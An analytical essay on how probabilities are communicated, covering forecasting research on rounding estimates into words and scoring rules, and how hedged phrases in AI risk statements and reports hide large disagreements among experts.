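Adding numbers in brackets makes the words clearer, but it is hardly an alternative to numerical estimates because it still relies on numbers. It is a compromise for writers who dislike bare percentages.

### Very small probabilities

Defined scales work worst for very low probabilities. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1%, so it includes both a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, which is 10,000 times smaller. The difference is unimportant for most purposes, but it matters if the event would kill all 8 billion people alive. A 1% risk then amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk to 8,000. A government might reasonably reorganise an industry in response to the first risk and do very little about the second.

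The intelligence scales are no better. Britain's "remote chance" goes up to about 5%, so it covers risks that differ by a factor of 50,000 or more. The American scale has no term for anything below 1%. If Barnes's analysts rounded their scores out of ten to the nearest whole number, every risk below 5% would become zero. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment that compares the IPCC's phrases with percentages, pairs "exceptionally unlikely" with 1%, the top of its range. That is a natural choice for a survey, but a reader who made the same choice would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

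The labels can also misrepresent how much people change their minds. In Hickman's cyberattack example, the first person's estimate rises a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, but the IPCC's label stays at "exceptionally unlikely". The second person's estimate barely moves, from 10% to 10.2%, yet on a strict reading the label changes from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

In the IPCC's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They point out that improbable outcomes can matter a great deal when they are large or irreversible, and they encourage authors to give quantitative estimates of them where possible. More generally, they say that with enough information it is better to state a range such as 90–95% without the defined terms. The writer who wanted AI researchers to adopt those terms also thought that they might be too coarse for extreme risks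 and that numbers were more important there.

One possible solution is to add two phrases to the table, one for risks below one in a thousand and another for risks below one in a million. But there is little reason to expect readers to understand them from ordinary usage. Most people in Kucharski's quiz took even "almost no chance" to mean between 1% and 10%, and Wintle and colleagues' participants put it higher than the American range of 1 to 5%. Readers would need the table to understand the new phrases, and most never open it.

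Printing the official range beside the phrase wouldn't help either, because "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" still fits both risks. The writer would have to give their own figure, such as "about one in 10,000". Many of the best-known estimates of AI catastrophe are 10% or more, so this matters less for the people who give them than for sceptics. A sceptic who calls the risk "exceptionally unlikely" could be correctly following the IPCC's table whether they think it is 1% or practically zero.

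## How much accuracy is lost when precise probabilities are rounded to words?

Even if every reader followed a defined scale exactly, rounding probabilities to words would discard the differences within each category. But those differences may be worth very little. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence. He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction" and concludes that the analyst is relying on gut feeling.

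A 2018 study tested how much accuracy rounding loses. It scored 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics, rounded each one to the midpoint of a category, and scored them again. If the finer detail had been worthless, the rounded forecasts would have scored about as well as the originals.

### Scoring a forecast

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, its 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and gave some an hour's training in topics such as base rates and cognitive biases. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters". According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving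 Probabilistic Predictions*, this group stayed highly accurate two years in a row. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

The study's main measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a single yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (*q* − *x*)²

where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a perfectly wrong one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

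Friedman and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who sees a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2018. The forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, if Assad loses the presidency and (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36, if he keeps it. He was still president at the end of 2018, so the forecast would have scored 0.36, though one miss doesn't show it was a bad forecast.

Over many questions, bad luck and bad judgment are easier to separate. If an event's true probability is *p*, the statistician David Aldous shows that a forecaster can expect a score of

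*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If an event has true probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected squared error (the Brier score) is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term remains even if the forecaster knows *p* and reports it exactly. If the original forecast was correct, rounding it to *q* adds the second term.

### From numbers to categories

Friedman and colleagues compared four ways of replacing numbers with words. The first was the seven-grade scale that American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, and the second was a National Intelligence Council scale with seven equal categories. The third used three equal categories to represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. The fourth used two categories to represent verbs such as "we judge" and "we assess", which suggest only that a statement is probably true.

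The table applies each system to the 60% forecast about Assad.

| System | Category containing 60% | Rounded forecast | Score if Assad goes | Score if Assad stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | – | 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| US scale of 2015 | 55–80% | 67.5% | 0.106 | 0.456 |
| Seven equal categories | 57–71% | 64.3% | 0.128 | 0.413 |
| Three equal categories | 33–67% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
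| Two equal categories | 50–100% | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 |

Rounding can improve a single forecast by luck. Since Assad stayed, three categories would have helped this forecaster by turning 60% into 50%. The study therefore needed a lot of questions. For each one, it calculated a rounding error, the percentage by which the score gets worse:

rounding error = (score after rounding − score before) / score before

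If rounding raises a group's score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error is 25%. Friedman and colleagues calculated one such figure per question for each group of forecasters, because people often revised their answers to a question and the 888,328 forecasts were therefore not independent.

Apart from luck, rounding can also help by removing differences between estimates. In 2011 the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the study, reports that when Obama pressed for details, the agency's deputy director said 60% and another CIA official said 95%. With only two categories, both answers would be rounded to 75%.

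A forecaster might give a 60% probability to each of 100 events and 95% to each of another 100. If 60 events in the first group and 95 in the second happen, the average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.144. Rounding every forecast to 75% raises it to 0.175, a rounding error of 22%. But if 75 events in each group happen, the forecaster saw a difference that didn't exist, and rounding improves the score from 0.219 to 0.188.

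*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) separates the effect of rounding on resolution from its effect on reliability. Resolution is how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen often from events that happen rarely, and rounding can reduce it by merging categories. Reliability is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and rounding can improve it by pulling overconfident forecasts back from the extremes. A positive rounding error means that the lost resolution outweighed any gain in reliability.

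### The losses

The table gives the mean rounding error in each group, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | US scale of 2015 | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
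| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Every figure is positive, so rounding lost some accuracy even for untrained people working alone. But forecasters as a whole lost only 0.7% under the official American scale, or about 0.001 on a score of 0.153. With seven equal categories, their mean loss of 1.9% was not statistically significant, although their median loss was.

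The American scale did better than seven equal categories because its lowest and highest grades are narrow, and many forecasts were near the ends. Nearly a fifth were exactly 0 or 100%. Its "unlikely" and "likely" grades are wider, which made most forecasts slightly worse even though the average loss fell. Better-chosen categories can therefore prevent much of the loss from rounding, even if no numbers are printed.

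The larger losses, from rounding to two or three categories, are relevant to reports that don't use the scale's terms. Friedman and colleagues point to the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, which included a scale of probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments, expressing only "high" or "moderate" confidence. The 11.8% loss assumes that readers treat these levels as ranges of probability. Officially, they describe the quality of the evidence, and a report that gave a confidence level alongside a probability would still convey the probability.

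Superforecasters' rounding errors look enormous as percentages partly because their original scores were so low. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.01. With two categories, the forecast becomes 25% and scores 0.0625, a rounding error of 525%. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The study rounded forecasts on a boundary up or down at random, so this one becomes 25% or 75% and scores 0.3125 on average. That is a rounding error of only 25%, but the score rises by 0.0625, slightly more than the first forecaster's increase of 0.0525.

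The mean percentage by which scores worsened can't be applied to the mean score. If the superforecasters' average score of 0.093 had worsened by 562%, it would have reached 0.62, but the worst possible score is 0.5625 when every forecast is 25% or 75%. A few questions with tiny original scores must be raising the mean percentage, so the median is a better guide. A superforecaster whose score of 0.032 worsened by the median of 141.7% would score about 0.077, still far better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

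These figures also leave out misreading, because the study gave each word the midpoint of its official range. If an analyst correctly puts an event at 30% and writes "unlikely", a reader who assumes the official midpoint of 32.5% adds about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. A reader who takes the word to mean 20%, the median in Kucharski's quiz, adds 0.01, and one who takes it to mean 5% adds 0.0625, a hundred times as much as the official midpoint does. Misreading is therefore probably a much bigger problem than rounding, at least for ordinary forecasters.

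Nobody in the tournament forecast in words, so, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, it was not an experiment comparing words with numbers. But they argue that analysts have to place a judgment on the number line before they can choose the right term from a scale. They also note that forecasts in words could not be scored, since nobody could tell whether "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%.

### How many categories forecasters could use

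For each question, the study also found the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be rounded without making the median score significantly worse. This number averaged 6.1 and was more than seven for 42% of the 375 questions with enough data. A question's region and topic did little to predict whether it needed more than seven categories.

The average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 categories, each about nine percentage points wide. That is finer than any of the official scales but far coarser than the 101 categories that whole percentages provide. The study's simplest regression implies about 3.6 categories for an otherwise average forecaster who was not a superforecaster.

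These are minimum figures, because a small loss is hard to detect in a small sample. People who had answered more questions appeared to use more categories, but Friedman and colleagues can't say how much of this came from experience rather than from having more data. An earlier test on Good Judgment Project forecasts had the same limitation. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points made superforecasters significantly less accurate, while two groups of ordinary forecasters showed no significant loss until the researchers rounded to the nearest third. Ordinary forecasters' finer distinctions may still have improved their accuracy by too little for the test to detect.

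About half of the study's forecasts were multiples of 10, and another quarter were other multiples of 5. After accounting for skill and effort, the study found that using fewer multiples of 10 did not predict how many probability categories a person could use. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues showing that superforecasters favour single percentage points, but notes that this doesn't in itself imply better Brier scores.

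Forecasting skill, the number of questions answered, an hour of training and working in a team all predicted the number of usable categories. Education, numeracy and cognitive style made no significant difference. Sherman Kent divided his colleagues into poets and mathematicians, and this result suggests that the poets could also give useful numbers with practice.

### Probabilities near zero

The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, so it matters most for catastrophes. The next table gives median rounding errors for the lower four categories, using the Brier score and an alternative, the logarithmic score. The upper three mirror the lowest three, because a 10% chance that something happens is a 90% chance that it doesn't.

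| Original forecast | All, Brier | Superforecasters, Brier | All, logarithmic | Superforecasters, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | −0.5% | 32.2% | −7.5% | 55.0% |
| 15–28% | 3.7% | 12.1% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| 29–42% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

In the lowest category, rounding slightly improved the median score of forecasters as a whole. On a typical question, 7% would have been slightly more accurate than their estimates of 1%, 5% or 10%. Rounding still made the mean Brier score 3.4% worse, so the more precise estimates did help on some questions. Superforecasters lost more accuracy from rounding in this category than in any other.

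The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does, and a single 0% forecast for an event that happens scores minus infinity. To avoid this, Friedman and colleagues changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% before applying it. This was sensible for comparing forecasts about elections and treaties, but it meant that the logarithmic test could not distinguish "impossible" from "one in a hundred". The Brier test barely distinguishes them either, since confusing 0% with 1% adds at most 0.0001 to the expected score if either figure is right.

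Take someone who correctly puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%. Rounding to the middle of the lowest category turns this into 7%. The addition to the expected Brier score is

(0.07 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.005

which is about the cost of rounding 50% to 57%. But the stated risk is now 70 times too high. The American scale of 2015 has a narrower bottom grade, centred on 3%, and would still overstate the risk by a factor of 30 while adding less than 0.001 to the score.

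Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks the measure fails for rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in 1,000. One forecaster says it is impossible and another says one in 400. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher, because zero is closer to one in 1,000 in absolute terms. Jewson would replace the Brier score entirely with the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened, which amounts to using the logarithmic score.

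The choice of scoring rule depends on which errors do the most harm. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit situations where overconfidence is less dangerous. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for rounding 0.1% to 7% is about seven times the penalty for rounding 50% to 57%. The logarithmic score also penalizes stating 0.1% when the truth is 7% more than three times as heavily as the reverse, while the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

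MacKay describes another score for earthquake forecasters. They would lose a fraction of their pay equal to the probability they stated, and would owe a further penalty if an earthquake struck. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten would cost them almost a tenth of their usual pay, but would reduce the penalty for an earthquake from 13.8 times that pay to 2.3 times. Forecasters would do best by stating the probability they believed, however small.

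The 2018 data could not have been informative about very small risks, however the forecasts were scored. If all 380 questions had concerned independent events with a probability of 0.1%, there would have been a 68% chance that none of the events happened. At 0.01%, the chance would have been 96%. The most likely result in both cases would have been no events, even though one risk is ten times the other.

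### Measuring precision in log-odds

The categories themselves may be the wrong shape. Equal steps in percentage points treat the difference between 1% and 6% like the difference between 50% and 55%. The pseudonymous forecasting writer niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, argues that precision should instead be measured in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On the log-odds scale, 50% is 0, 7% is about −2.6 and 0.1% is about −6.9. Rounding 0.1% to 7% is therefore as large a step as rounding 50% to 98.7%, which is too large a change to dismiss as rounding. Categories of equal width in log-odds would span fewer percentage points closer to zero, and would put 0.1%, 1% and 7% in separate categories.

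The case for log-odds is strong for rare disasters, where ratios matter more than percentage points, but weaker for decisions that depend on a threshold.

niplav also objects to rounding as a method. In small samples, rounding can improve scores by chance, and drastic rounding towards 50% rewards forecasters who are worse than chance. The first problem is less serious with hundreds of questions. The second is arguably a virtue, because if removing detail improves someone's forecasts, the detail was misleading.

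As an alternative, niplav added random noise to forecasts in log-odds and measured how much it took to worsen the average logarithmic score by 0.01. The less noise this took, the more precise the forecasts were supposed to be. The noise widths were 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.19 for Metaculus and 1.32 for PredictionBook, a site where people record personal predictions. (niplav gives these in bits, but a worked example in the article uses natural logarithms.) With a noise width of 1.2, a forecast of 50% could move anywhere between about 35% and 65%, and a forecast of 1% anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.8%.

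Noise of this kind lowers the expected logarithmic score of any set of forecasts, even one that contains no information. Someone who answered 50% to every question would lose 0.01 at a width of about 0.98, and so would count as more precise than all four of these collections. The test mostly measures how close the forecasts are to 0 or 100%, so it can neither confirm nor refute the 2018 result.

There seems to have been no independent replication since. The 2015 draft reached the same conclusions from 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions, but it used earlier data from the same tournament. niplav describes one attempt, by a user called tenthkrige, to round Metaculus forecasts in odds. The platform's combined prediction appeared to support finer distinctions than the simple community forecast, which fits the finding that better forecasters lose more from rounding. But niplav read the values off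 a chart and found them hard to judge.

### Forecasts decades ahead

Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues checked whether easy, last-minute forecasts explained the results. They separated out 109,240 near-certain forecasts made in a question's final two weeks, divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon, and found generally similar results in each. But even the longest-range forecasts had to be resolved during the study, and they say their data cannot cover horizons of several years. Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by 2070, a horizon of 49 years, which is more than 200 times the study's average.

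It is also unclear who would count as a superforecaster on such questions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. The superforecasters had earned their title on short-term questions. If their skill carries over to AI, rounding their estimates could discard a lot of information. If it doesn't, rounding may affect their estimates more as it did those of the ordinary forecasters, whose typical score improved slightly when every estimate below 14% became 7%.

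Very small estimates may also be unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about follow-up work to that tournament, explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. Someone who says 0.1% might have said 1% if the question had come with more discussion. That is a reason to doubt the exact figure, but rounding it to 7% would add a further error without correcting the original one.

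Rounding distorts higher estimates less, such as those of Amodei and Hinton. Under the American scale, a 10% risk becomes "very unlikely", which has a midpoint of 12.5%. Replacing 10% with that midpoint adds about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score and raises the stated risk by a quarter, a difference that would matter to few policies.

Small rounding errors, like misreadings, can still build up when probabilities are multiplied, as in Carlsmith's argument. If each of six steps has a probability of 60%, the whole chain has a probability of 4.7%. Rounding each step to 67.5%, the middle of "likely" on the American scale, gives 9.5%, about twice as much. The 2018 study scored each forecast separately, so its results do not include this loss.

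## Do hedged statements about AI risk hide disagreement?

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gave numerical probabilities, so researchers could calculate how much accuracy would be lost by rounding them to words. Public statements about AI risk are usually worded from the start, often with phrases that no official scale defines, such as "could", "very low" or "cannot rule out". Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can both accept many of these statements.

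The best-known example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, as it should with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to whole societies. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

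The sentence contains no probability or date, and doesn't mention that experts disagree. Anyone who thought the risk high enough to deserve priority could sign it, and because extinction would kill everyone, a risk well below 1% could be high enough. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, Amodei's of 10 to 25%, and an estimate of 0.1% are all consistent with the sentence. Readers can't see the disagreement in the list of names either, since it includes only people who agreed. The center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, notes that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but none from Meta, where Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist.

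The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was stronger, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had compared only how much priority the dangers deserve. Someone who agreed with LeCun that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one could still have signed the statement, but would probably have objected to the headline.

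### A report that admits disagreement

Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced with help from over 100 experts, including some nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report acknowledges that expert opinion on the likelihood of such scenarios "varies greatly". Some experts consider them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to merit attention given their potential severity. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

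The summary of expert opinion contains no percentages, so a policymaker can learn from it that experts disagree and why, but not by how much. "Implausible" could mean one in a million or 2%, and "sufficiently likely" to merit attention could mean 0.1% or 60%.

"Plausible" can cover just as wide a range of probabilities. The authors write that between now and 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Since these outcomes exclude one another, at most one of them can have a probability above 50%. The sentence would be true whether each had a one-in-three chance or one had a 90% chance and the others 5% each. The authors also report that some experts find human extinction "plausible".

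Governments commissioned the report so that institutions could act on AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". That is difficult to do for loss of control without some idea of how likely it is. The authors could reasonably leave out a single consensus figure, because they consider the likelihood unusually ambiguous and one figure would have misrepresented a divided field. But they could have printed the range of experts' estimates to show how much opinion varies.

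Writers can also say outright that they are not giving an estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states that it does not assess how likely the scenarios it discusses are. Such a statement keeps readers from mistaking the lack of an estimate for a low one.

### "Could" and "cannot rule out"

Hedges such as "could" make an even weaker claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that loss of control "could also occur" if people deliberately release highly autonomous AI systems. This statement is compatible with any probability above zero and doesn't indicate whether experts agree about the risk. That may be enough for a list of research priorities, whose readers are deciding what to study, but it would be much less useful to someone deciding whether to ban such releases.

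Companies often write that they "cannot rule out" a danger. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

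A company might use this wording when its tests found nothing but were too weak to be conclusive, or when they strongly suggested that the model was dangerous. The phrase would fit a probability of 3% in the first case and 80% in the second. It also concerns what the model can do, and a model with a dangerous capability may never cause a catastrophe.

Saying that a company "cannot rule out" a danger is less evasive when the company has a rule to add safeguards unless its tests rule the danger out. The phrase then means that the rule requires safeguards, and colleagues who privately put the chance of the danger at 3% and 80% can agree to add them without settling which figure is right. Readers still need to know how strong the evidence must be for the company to rule the danger out.

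### Anthropic's "very low"

Anthropic uses words that look more like estimates. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company rated four kinds of catastrophic risk from its models:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
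| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no percentages for these ratings. "Very low but not negligible" could mean 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or perhaps more, since "very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale starts at 5%. A reader might also infer that the risk from automated research is negligible, because it is the only "very low" risk without "but not negligible" attached, but the summary does not say this. The last rating expresses uncertainty, but it does not say that other experts would give a different rating.

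Anthropic applies the sabotage rating "very low but not negligible" to two quantities. One is the risk that its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the other is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Even if the second were several times the first, the phrase could still describe both.

The report does contain a number for how much harm sabotage might do. Anthropic focuses on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but the size of that increase depends on the initial likelihood. An increase of half would raise a likelihood of 0.1% to 0.15%, or one of 20% to 30%.

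METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, agreed with the ratings for sabotage and automated research in its published reviews, but had reservations about both. METR (2026) thought that several of the claims supporting the sabotage rating were weak, and it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It found the company's evidence on automated research inadequate and would probably have rejected that rating if it had relied on that evidence alone. The two organisations may or may not have had similar probabilities in mind when they agreed on "very low", but METR's comments on the evidence were probably more useful than a percentage would have been, because they show where the case for the rating needs work.

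The ratings are hardest to interpret when they change. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, rated the risk from its new Claude Mythos Preview model as very low, but higher than for previous models. The risk had risen but the label had stayed the same, much as the intelligence agencies in 1951 gave "added emphasis" to "serious possibility" without changing the phrase. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its description of two newer models, whose alignment risk was "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. Readers of the correction could not tell how large the error was.

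In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low". Axios attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's argument still pointed to very low risk from the main pathways to harm, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. A reader who saw only the new label might think Anthropic had found the models to be more dangerous.

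Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a company is 95% sure that its safety argument is sound. If it is, the risk is 0.1%, and if it isn't, the risk is 10%. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times the figure the safety argument supports, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Publishing these numbers would give readers a company's estimate and the reason for it, neither of which they can learn from the word "low". Mowshowitz, who doubts several of Anthropic's claims, also thinks uncertainty about them justifies calling the risk at least "low".

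According to Mowshowitz, the August report defines this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm, which depends on how bad the outcomes would be as well as how probable they are. "Low" is therefore not strictly a probability phrase, although many readers will treat it as one.

How readers interpret such statements is partly guesswork. Kucharski's quiz, Wintle and colleagues' experiment with intelligence reports, and Juanchich and colleagues' climate studies did not cover AI risk, and the quiz did not include the phrase "very low but not negligible". Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people Anthropic's ratings, asking what probabilities the ratings convey, and comparing the answers with what the company's staff say they meant.

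### What people say when asked for a number

Several surveys have asked people for their own estimates. The oldest in the table is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the four-month debate between specialists and superforecasters. The next is from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median |
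|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | Same | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| | Concerned participants | Same | 20% |
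| Existential security summit, 2026 | Leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Individual estimates differ much more than the medians do. Among specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Depending on how AI Impacts worded its question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, although the median for most versions was 5%. A politician who heard only that "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" would know little more about the disagreement than one who heard that extinction was "possible".

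The newest of these surveys, from February 2026, covers 59 summit attendees who agreed to share their answers. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. Most attendees had chosen to work on such risks, and critics complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views. The median is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. But even among people who all take the danger seriously, the highest estimate was 19 times the lowest.

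In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration to find out why people disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The researchers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap shows how far apart thoughtful people can be rather than how far apart they typically are.

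The sceptics don't fit neatly into either camp described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Most would presumably join the experts who think the danger deserves attention, alongside people whose estimates are more than a hundred times theirs. The report acknowledges that experts disagree, but its wording groups them differently than their numerical estimates would.

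### "A real possibility" at 0.1% and at 25%

Both groups in the project could have endorsed the statement that an AI catastrophe by 2100 is "a real possibility". Someone who put the risk at 25% would find the statement obvious, and someone who put it at 0.1% could accept it because the stakes are so high. A reader might think both groups' estimates are higher than they are, since most people in Kucharski's quiz put the similar phrase "realistic possibility" between 25% and 80%.

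The difference matters when someone has to pay to reduce the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. At the groups' initial medians, it would remove

0.10% × 0.1 = 0.01 percentage points for the sceptic

25% × 0.1 = 2.5 percentage points for the concerned participant

If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the measure would save 800,000 lives in expectation by the sceptic's estimate and 200 million by the other's. Both should support it if its downsides are small. Both should oppose it if delaying AI would lead to 300 million deaths, for example by holding up medical research. They would disagree if the number of deaths fell between their two estimates, say at 10 million, and readers could not foresee this if both had only called the catastrophe "a real possibility".

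The example assumes that both people expect the measure to work equally well, which is doubtful. The sceptics and the concerned had different ideas of how a catastrophe would happen, so they might also disagree about which measures would prevent one.

One sceptical participant argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. That is a good argument for measures worth taking even at 1%, but not for more drastic ones. A government that would accept a severe recession to avoid a 25% risk might reasonably refuse to accept one to avoid a 1% risk.

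80,000 Hours reported in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics think there is "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". The sceptics in the project had given a median of 30% for a list of severe outcomes over that period, but the phrase would have fitted 3% equally well.

### Exposing a disagreement without settling it

Participants in the project spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. By the end, the sceptics' median risk estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, which was still 167 times the sceptics' estimate.

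Even this narrowing had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about questions such as how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. More fundamentally, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

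Carlsmith had hoped that numbers would make disagreement more productive, and the results offer limited support for this. Because everyone had given probabilities, Rosenberg and colleagues could calculate how much each group would change its mind if a particular event happened by 2030. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

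So the numbers helped the participants see how large their disagreement was and how little the next few years were likely to resolve it. Nobody could have calculated this from a phrase like "a real possibility". But the results give little reason to expect people to converge once they have stated their probabilities.

### What a shared p(doom) can hide

Two people can also give the same number and disagree. The sceptics and the concerned group nearly agreed, with medians of 30% and 40%, when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and a collapse in people's well-being. A sceptic's p(doom) could therefore be 0.12% or 30%, depending on the question.

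The similar figures hid a large disagreement about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects the danger within a few decades has a much stronger reason to act now than someone who expects it in four centuries, even if both put its probability at 35%.

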